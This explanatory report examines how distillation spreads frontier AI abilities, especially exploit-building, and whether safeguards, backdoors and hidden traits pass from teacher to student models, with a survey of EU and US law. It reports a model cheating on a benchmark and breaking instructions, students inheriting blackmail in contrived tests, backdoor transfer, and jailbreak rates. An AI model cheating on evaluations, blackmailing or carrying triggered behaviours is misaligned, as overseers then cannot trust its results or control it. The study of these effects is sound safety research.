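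Ten runs are too few to give a precise success rate. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and if the true rate were 10%, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Retrying is cheap with some open models. UK AISI put the cost of a full run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

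The security company Irregular similarly found that Kimi K3 had made progress but lagged behind closed models. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly tested model scored zero on its set of long attack scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so that summer.

### GLM-5.3 closes much of the gap

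Kimi K3's failure to produce a full exploit soon stopped being a good guide to what open-weight models could do. In August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to Zhipu's model card *GLM-5.3*, all of the improvement came from post-training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, while the best closed model in Zhipu's comparison scored 78.0%. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks with a six-hour limit, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 293 for the best closed model.

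These are the developer's own figures, but outside testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview had first done that April. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The article also reports that on 100 separate tasks that Anthropic keeps private, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never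 did.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so evidence from outside Anthropic is especially useful. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Mozilla had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. GLM-5.3 built one-click exploits for six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

Benchmark successes don't always reflect skill, though. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular saw the model complete multistage attacks but also saw it break its instructions in a separate evaluation.

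Anthropic's comparison implies that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind when it matched Mythos Preview in August. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag. On Epoch AI's index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The estimates may differ because a model can catch up on one benchmark while remaining further behind on others.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
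|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates differ on whether hacking ability takes longer to spread than general ability. Epoch AI finds a longer lag for hacking, CAISI finds a shorter one for GLM-5.2, and the tests differ too much to settle the question. In all the estimates, open-weight models reach a given level of hacking ability less than a year after frontier models do.

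### Do refusals explain the gap in exploits?

Kimi K3 came much closer to the best American models on general benchmarks than on exploits. The Decoder suggested this gap could be a sign of distillation. If Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers, as a White House official alleges, those answers would have covered general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computers, so the answers would have contained few exploits.

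The Decoder thought the joint test supported this explanation. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, and so measured abilities that paying customers can hardly reach. The test shows that the leading models have skills that are difficult to copy through a public API, but not that Moonshot would have copied them if it could, or that this difficulty is why K3 lacks them.

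Closed models of similar general ability offer one check, because their developers did not depend on another company's model for exploits. If those models also find flaws well but exploit them poorly, refusals aren't needed to explain the pattern. The table uses Zhipu's figures for CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, and ExploitBench, which measures how far it gets in exploiting them.

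| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0 | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1 | 40.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 76.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 finds flaws about as well as Kimi K3 and is only moderately better at exploiting them. Anthropic had full access to its own models, so another provider's refusals can't explain Opus 4.8's result. CAISI measured similar ExploitBench scores for Opus 4.8 (38.1%) and GPT-5.5 (40.7%). GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 both score about 158 on Epoch AI's general index. K3 was therefore roughly 9 points behind a closed model of the same general capability on ExploitBench, compared with 44 points behind the very best models.

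Most of this can be explained more simply by the fact that building a full exploit is harder than finding a flaw, and models from every developer learn to do it later. Models a few months behind overall will then look close on the easier test and far behind on the harder one. Refusals might account for some of the remaining 9 points, but so might differences in how the testers ran the models.

GLM-5.3 is also a problem for this explanation. If teacher models' refusals had been the main obstacle, Zhipu would have needed a way around them to more than double its score in two months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Exploits suit this kind of training because software can check whether an attack worked, so the model can learn from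 its own successes without seeing a teacher write an exploit. Zhipu says the ability developed faster than it expected.

A developer that does want examples to imitate could get them from an open-weight model. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 carried out exploit-building tasks without refusing, and GLM-5.3 can now produce some complete exploits. Refusals by closed models therefore restrict only one source of training data. They protect even less if a teacher model's harmless-looking answers can increase a student model's harmful abilities, which researchers have begun to study.

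Refusals may still slow some developers down. Practising in controlled environments requires realistic targets, a reliable way to score attempts and a lot of computing power, which a small group may not have. Thousands of worked exploits from a frontier model could help such a group a great deal, though Zhipu's success shows that a well-funded company can do without them.

### Other reasons for the gap

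Less computing power is another possible explanation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3, with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or about 11 times as much. A model with less training might do as well as one with more on familiar coding tasks but still fail at tasks that combine many difficult steps, such as writing an exploit.

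The amount and type of reinforcement learning probably matter too. By practising long tasks, a model learns to recover from mistakes and keep track of what it has tried. Irregular found that Kimi K3 did this more consistently than GLM-5.2, which may explain why K3 got further through the simulated network. Some of the difference in hacking scores could therefore come from better general training for long tasks rather than from more knowledge of security.

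Companies also have different priorities. Moonshot may have used its limited computing power for coding and office work because customers pay for them. Zhipu chose to train on security tasks and presents the result as a tool for defenders. A low score on exploits can mean that the company hasn't tried hard to improve it, in which case the score could rise quickly.

The gap also appeared before Kimi K3. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model came within about 3 points of GPT-5 on the science questions in GPQA but solved only 40.0% of the hacking problems in Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5% on Cybench, even though it did much worse than K2 Thinking on GPQA. How well a model answers science questions is a poor guide to how well it hacks, whether or not its developer distilled another model.

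### Why these tests can't isolate distillation

All of these tests compare finished models. They can measure how well each model hacks, but they can't show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from training on the answers of another company's model, because K3 and Claude also differ in their base models, their training data, the amount of computing used to train them and the tasks they were trained on.

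As with general ability, that would require comparing two versions of one base model, one trained on the teacher's outputs and one trained without them. A third version, trained on the teacher's answers to everything except security questions, would test the refusal explanation directly.

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come closest to such a comparison because they share a base model. The difference between them shows how much post-training can add to hacking ability, and none of that gain would appear in an ordinary count of pre-training compute. But Zhipu hasn't said exactly what went into the post-training. If Anthropic is right that Zhipu had Claude write tasks and judge answers that summer, distillation may have helped build the practice material, even if Claude never wrote an exploit for Zhipu.

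A short lag supports the claim that dangerous capabilities spread quickly. But it's weak evidence that they spread through distillation, because developers who didn't distill but had less money and fewer chips would also trail the frontier by some months.

### Biology, chemistry and autonomous work

There is much less evidence about biological and chemical weapons than about hacking. UK AISI's study of the lag and the joint test of Kimi K3 cover only hacking. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro include science but don't measure whether either model could help someone make such a weapon.

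Open-weight models are close to the frontier on academic science. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on GPQA, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's 90.9%. On olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, against 79.5% for Opus 4.8 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. But a model can do well on olympiad problems without being able to help with practical laboratory work.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI measured detail by looking for relevant keywords and didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so fluent but useless instructions could score well. The result is therefore mainly evidence about how often the models refuse. CAISI's report has no equivalent questions for chemistry.

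The results on hacking may not carry over to biology. Zhipu could let its model practise attacks because a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works. Laboratory procedures can't be checked that way, so a developer would need real experiments or expert judgement to reward the right answers. Without that practice, a model depends more on what it learned in pre-training or from a teacher's answers, so refusals by closed models could matter more in biology than in hacking. But a model that has read the scientific literature already has much of the background knowledge, even if its teacher refused to provide it. Researchers would need controlled experiments with distilled models to tell which effect is larger.

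There is more evidence for the third kind of danger, autonomous work, though most of it concerns programming. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 42.5 on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long software projects, compared with 19.4 for GLM-5.2. On PostTrainBench, in which a model has to improve another model by training it, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8, GLM-5.2 scored 31.7, and the best model in the comparison scored 41.8. If these figures are right, an open-weight model is now close to the frontier on one small part of AI research. The benchmarks don't test whether a model could choose a worthwhile research question or whether it would try to escape its operators' control.

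## Do safeguards and hidden behaviours carry over?

Besides measuring a teacher model's skill, safety testers check what it refuses to do and look for behaviour its developer didn't intend. A student inherits some of these refusals and unintended behaviours but not others, depending on its training examples, its base model and what its developer does after distillation. Testers can therefore learn less about a student from its teacher's results than they could if it reliably inherited them all.

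### Safeguards inside and around a model

Developers protect a closed model by training it to refuse certain requests and by adding protections outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers, identity checks on new accounts, and monitoring for suspicious use.

Protections that run outside the model, such as filters, can't pass to a student. A filter is a separate program on the provider's servers, and the student learns only from the text the provider returns. A blocked answer leaves the student's developer with one fewer training example but doesn't teach the student to filter. The developer has to build new protections, and if it publishes the student's parameters, other people can run the model without those protections.

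A trained refusal is text, so a student model can learn it. If the teacher model answers a question about nerve agents with "I can't help with that", a developer can train the student to give the same answer. But a developer who wants programming skill has little reason to ask the teacher about nerve agents, and would probably discard any refusals it collected by accident.

### How often distilled models refuse

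Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the original. Kimi K3's behaviour fits this claim. UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network. But Moonshot denies having distilled K3, and it may have chosen not to train the model to refuse such tasks.

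The students of DeepSeek's R1 are a clearer case, because DeepSeek has said how it trained them. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests all six students on risky questions in Chinese and compares them with ordinary chat models of the same size and family. The table shows how often each model refused and how often it gave a harmful answer.

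| Model size and family | Chat model refused | R1 student refused | Chat model harmful | R1 student harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, Qwen | 59.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| 7 billion, Qwen | 64.2% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| 8 billion, Llama | 60.7% | 59.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 14 billion, Qwen | 63.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| 32 billion, Qwen | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| 70 billion, Llama | 52.5% | 55.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

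The students refused about as often as the chat models, and four of the six gave fewer harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues say the students were built from the chat models, but *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites DeepSeek's documentation and lists plain base models as the starting points for the four students in the middle rows. Those four never had the chat models' safety training, so they must have learned to refuse from R1's answers or during pre-training.

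These questions covered discrimination and violations of social values, so the results provide little evidence about weapons or hacking. R1 itself was easy to misuse. Zhang and colleagues cite a test by Robust Intelligence, a Cisco subsidiary, and the University of Pennsylvania in which attacks using 50 harmful prompts succeeded every time.

A student's refusals may also be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the first sentence of reasoning mostly determined whether R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student refused, while in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the decision developed more gradually. One possible reason is that the student had learned to imitate careful reasoning without fully using it to decide.

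### Can a developer copy the refusals on purpose?

A developer who wants a safer student can train it on safe answers. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), an R1 student's safety improved by 25.3% after training on data from Qwen3-8B, although its reasoning got worse. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning. Refusals rose by 18 percentage points with no significant loss of reasoning ability.

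Copying a teacher's refusals can also make a student less safe. In the 2026 paper *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, researchers trained three students on a teacher's safe refusals, and all three became easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. Jailbreak success rates rose by up to 16.6 points. The main cause seems to have been nuanced refusals to borderline requests. Training on simple refusals alone reduced the success rate by 6.7 points for a Llama student and 1.7 points for a Qwen student, but still raised it by 7 points for a small Gemma student. All three students also got worse at maths.

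Reasoning traces cause a similar problem. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that student models remained easy to attack after training on a reasoning model's safe answers. Some of the teacher's traces never identified the request as harmful, while others did but wavered or included harmful detail anyway. Removing all of these traces would have left only 6.6% of the data.

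Anthropic's claim is therefore right about outer protections but too general about refusals. A student model's refusals come from its base model and its training data, and the developer largely controls the data. Distillation itself doesn't strip refusals out. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. A developer can evidently use a teacher model to add the restrictions it wants, which may have nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

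### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on traits that its answers never mention. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the experiment works:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher to love a certain animal, such as owls or cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
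3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a student on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instruction.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes names the teacher's.

The original effect required the teacher and student to share a base model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a proof that helps explain why. If two models start with identical parameters, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't move the student away from the teacher on the objective used to train the teacher. Learning to predict the teacher's numbers pulls the student's parameters towards the teacher's, so the student can acquire the teacher's preference for owls even if the numbers contain no coded message about them.

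More harmful traits can spread in the same way. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, instructed a teacher to be evil and trained students only on numbers it generated. On 300 safety questions, students of an ordinary teacher gave unsafe answers 2.0% of the time. The rate for students of the evil teacher was 10.7% after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000. When asked how to make a quick buck, one student suggested scamming people online. A developer who checked only a small trial run could have underestimated the problem.

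Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. Most of these experiments, including Dong's, use LoRA, which saves compute by freezing a model's original parameters and training a small set of additional ones. When they trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One Qwen student of a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without one. The original model mentioned them in 9%.

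The need for a shared base model also limits the danger from distilling closed models. A company that queries Claude doesn't have Claude's base model, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models. Dong and colleagues still found some transfer, though the results were noisier. Subliminal learning is a more realistic concern when a developer fine-tunes an open-weight model and uses it to teach another copy.

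### Backdoors and what the student can see

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. It worries testers because a model can pass every ordinary test and still misbehave when someone uses the trigger.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, gave teacher models a backdoor by training them to refuse any request that contained certain words. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of these requests. Students trained on the teachers' text, which contained no examples of the backdoor, refused at most 3%. Students trained on the teachers' output probabilities for ordinary prompts refused 19% to 85.5%, so the probabilities evidently contained traces of the backdoor that the text did not.

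A closed model's backdoor is unlikely to reach a student model whose developer sees only text, unless the trigger appears in the prompts. An open-weight teacher is riskier because developers can read its probabilities. Removing suspicious tokens may not help, since *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors and capabilities can pass through filtered probabilities.

Knowledge of test questions passed through text as well. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on GPQA questions and used its answers to unrelated prompts to train a small student. The student's GPQA score rose from 26.3% to 31.3%, while a teacher that hadn't studied the questions produced no gain. The effect is small, since random guessing would score about 25%. But it means a student's score can be inflated even if its developer checked the training data for test questions and found none.

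### Traits that pass between different models

Recent experiments have found that a model can pick up traits from another model's ordinary answers even when the two don't share a base. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training set, then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the answers. The student acquired Gemini 3.1 Pro's habits of doubting that the year was really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. Both habits largely disappeared when the researchers trained on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts instead.

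They traced the blackmail mainly to 540 role-play prompts. Deleting those prompts made almost no difference, but replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed the behaviour. If a developer deletes suspicious examples, the student model may therefore still learn the same behaviour from the rest.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated the blackmail experiment with models from different companies. The teacher, Google's Gemma 4, blackmailed almost every time. Training an NVIDIA model on Gemma's answers to 20,000 general prompts raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-playing prompts had no effect, but replacing the answers reduced the rate to 9%. A Qwen base model trained on the same teacher's answers hardly ever blackmailed, so a trait that passes to one student may not pass to another.

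Political censorship also carried over from one company's model to another's. Conmy trained a small Llama model on 20,000 answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, after removing the 4 that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China. The student still denied about 35% of documented facts that are embarrassing to the Chinese government, compared with 1% for the Llama model before this training and 44% for the teacher. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers reduced the student's rate to about 5%.

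Filtering also fails for models that act on their own. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), unsafe behaviour still carried over after explicit examples were removed. Rewording the data may not be enough either, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which hidden traits remained after faithful paraphrasing.

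A teacher model with weak safeguards can also pass on that weakness. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered two chat models to be less likely to refuse, then trained student models only on those models' harmless answers. The students became more likely to answer harmful requests.

Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, but whether a student uses its teacher's name is a poor guide to what else it inherited. One of Conmy's Qwen students learned to call itself Gemma and to express Gemma's unusual despair when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. After Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Google or its models from the training data, the new student stopped calling itself Gemma but expressed just as much despair.

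### The CTGT study

A July 2026 study by CTGT, a company that builds distilled models for regulated businesses, found no inherited censorship after using DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to solve finance problems. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, says distillation worked well for finance. However, the 83.6% finance score in the announcement belongs to a version that learned from gpt-oss-120b itself.

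To test for censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a sensitive Chinese topic with a comparable one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political questions, DeepSeek's scores differed by 45 points between the Chinese and non-Chinese topics. Every student model's gap was within one point of its original model's.

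The conflict with Conmy's result probably comes from the training data.

| | CTGT | Conmy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Student | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Training prompts | About 200, all on finance | 20,000, on general subjects |
| Inherited censorship | None found | False denials rose from 1% to 35% |

The studies also used different models, training methods and measures of censorship, so the training data may not fully explain their different results. Still, a student trained on a few hundred finance problems has little chance to learn how its teacher discusses politics, whereas one trained on thousands of general questions might learn this.

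Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* points out that CTGT tested only one pairing of teacher and student and didn't test general safety refusals. The headline overstates the result. CTGT started with an American model that never had the censorship, and the finance training didn't add any, so CTGT didn't remove censorship from DeepSeek. CTGT published its questions and code, so outsiders can reuse the test. But they can't examine the adapters, the small sets of added parameters that hold what the DeepSeek-taught students learned, because CTGT didn't publish them.

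### Can auditors reuse a probe?

Auditors with access to a student's parameters can look for signs of danger inside it. One common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The probe gives each prompt a score

s = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A high score suggests that the request is harmful.

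Tsatsos tested whether a probe trained on a base model still worked after distillation, using four of R1's students and the base models they came from. The measure was AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On the main set of prompts, the four probes' AUCs were 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by no more than 0.011 on the students.

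The probes worked even though distillation had changed the students' activations considerably. The direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. If this rotation alone had reduced the separation between the two groups, each probe would have kept a fraction of it equal to the cosine of the angle, or about 82% to 86%. The probes kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions they don't measure.

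An auditor with a good probe for a popular base model may therefore be able to reuse the probe on the many students that developers build from that model. The probe still makes many mistakes. On a second set of prompts, the students' probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

The study also doesn't test whether anything carries over from the teacher, because Tsatsos transferred the probes to each student from its own base model, not from R1. Tsatsos didn't measure the students' behaviour either, and a model may answer a harmful request even when a probe detects that it is harmful.

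### Using a teacher's results to test a student

The teacher's capability results are the most useful to someone testing a student, if the original testers switched off the teacher's filters and worked around its refusals. These results show which dangerous skills to look for first. They don't set an upper limit on what the student can do, because it may improve further through RL, as Zhipu says GLM-5.3 did at hacking.

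It is also worth checking a student model for its teacher's bad behaviours, especially if it learned from a wide range of the teacher's answers. A clean result for the teacher offers only limited reassurance about the student, because Google DeepMind's student models blackmailed more often than their teachers did, and a student can bring problems from its own base model.

A tester can learn nothing about the student from results for the teacher's filters, and very little from results for the teacher's refusals. Even if a closed model blocks every request for help with a weapon, its student can block none of them, or can refuse reliably because the student's developer trained it separately.

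To predict a student's behaviour without testing it, someone would need to know its teachers, its base model, which answers the developer kept and what training came afterwards. Outsiders rarely know all of this. They disagree, for example, about whether Claude was an important teacher for Kimi K3.

Even a direct test of the student can miss an inherited trait. The wolf-loving student seemed almost normal without its usual system prompt. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also found that a trait can remain detectable inside a model after it stops affecting the model's behaviour. Testers therefore need to try a student under several different system prompts and, if they have its parameters, also examine its activations.

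## Which developers do current laws and testing agreements leave out?

A developer has to test a student model only if a law or a promise covers that developer. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to test for dangerous capabilities, while California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. A start-up that fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model on a teacher's outputs would be at about a fifth of the EU's compute threshold and about a fiftieth of the American ones.

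### Testing a model and publishing a plan

The AI Act places its strictest duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists these duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, collecting information about serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. The law requires the evaluation regardless of the provider's own policies.

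California's SB 53 leaves much more to the company. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, and how it uses outside assessors. It must follow this framework and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The law doesn't list any tests, set a pass mark or require an outside tester, so a company that skips a biology test before a release violates the law only if it promised that test in its framework.

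Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit, but the auditor examines the company's compliance, not the model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the audit report covers whether the developer has substantially followed the framework rules and how its internal controls work. An auditor could approve a company that kept all its promises even if they were weak.

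| Law | Who has the main duties | Must they test? | What else must they do? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Yes | Reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Only as their own framework provides | Publish the framework and summaries of risk assessments | January 2026 |
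| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California, and register with the state | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as New York, and pay for an annual audit | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

### Whom the EU rules reach

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that seemed to exceed this threshold at the end of 2024, when no known model exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>. The European Commission can change the threshold as technology improves.

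The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists some of the criteria: the model's size, its results on benchmarks and evaluations, and how widely people use it in the EU. This is the only provision in the four laws that could cover a distilled model because of what it can do.

Using it that way presents two difficulties. First, the Commission needs evidence about the model's abilities, which usually means that somebody has already tested it. Second, the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A student model that can build exploits as well as the best model of six months ago may be dangerous without matching today's best. The Commission can also consider a model's impact, which gives it some flexibility, but a definition based on the frontier is poorly suited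 to dangers from models slightly behind it.

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Providers of open-source models are exempt from only some of its requirements. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, they needn't keep the usual technical documentation or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

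### How the EU counts a teacher's work

The recitals of the AI Act, which explain how to interpret it, include the generation of synthetic data in a model's training compute. This looks like a direct answer to distillation, but it makes little difference to a small developer. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token, writing four billion tokens takes

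2 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (4 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

Generating those tokens takes about ten times the compute the student needs to learn from them, but less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. A developer would need to generate about five trillion tokens with this teacher to reach the threshold through data generation alone. This count still excludes the compute that trained the teacher.

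The rule could still matter to a large company that generates trillions of tokens. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for the removal of any requirement to track the compute used to generate synthetic data. It argued that developers discard much of this data and can't isolate the compute behind the part they keep. Someone who buys answers through an API would also struggle to estimate the compute, because closed providers rarely disclose how many parameters their models use.

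The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on counting training compute. According to Mayer Brown (2025), providers can estimate it from their chip use or the model's architecture, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer who reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could therefore have used as much as 10.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is over the threshold.

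The EU also has a disclosure rule that applies more directly to distillation. Every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source providers, must publish a summary of its training data. Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* says the provider must state whether it used synthetic data from other AI models and, if so, identify those models. A Chinese company that trained a model on Claude's answers and offered it in the EU would have to name Claude, even if training used far less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The rule doesn't require a safety test, but testers could use an honest summary to identify the teacher model and look up its test results. A company that obtained the answers in breach of the teacher's terms has an obvious reason not to disclose them.

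### When someone modifies an existing model

Most small developers who distill start from another company's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the EU treats them as providers only if their modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

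A start-up would rarely use that much compute. If the original developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, the start-up would have to fine-tune it on more than 3 trillion. It can often estimate the original compute from the published number of parameters and tokens. If it can't, the guidelines set a fixed threshold, which for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A start-up fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model would reach that at about 170 billion tokens.

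That figure comes from the guidelines' lower threshold, for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's working paper had suggested 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), but the final guidelines use 10<sup>23</sup>. Developers of models between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP have duties on documentation, copyright and training data, but no duty to test for dangerous capabilities.

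Mayer Brown notes that even a modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, such as providing information about the data used for it. This limit makes sense for a company that adapts a chatbot to answer questions about insurance, but it works less well for distillation, where a few hundred examples can be enough to change a model's abilities greatly, as Hu and colleagues showed with their maths student model.

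### Three states with the same definition

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in nearly the same words, as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Connecticut's whistleblower law uses the same thresholds, according to Wilson Sonsini. A model trained with too little compute to be covered in one of these states is therefore not covered in any of them.

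The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by stopping the original run just below it and then doing a large amount of reinforcement learning. But the definition doesn't mention synthetic data, and none of the teacher model's training counts.

The laws are less clear about a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model already trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The resulting model seems to qualify as a frontier model, because the computing power used in the original training run counts toward the threshold. But California defines a frontier *developer* by how much computing power that developer used or intends to use, and the start-up used very little. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain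 frontier models to check whether the laws cover them.

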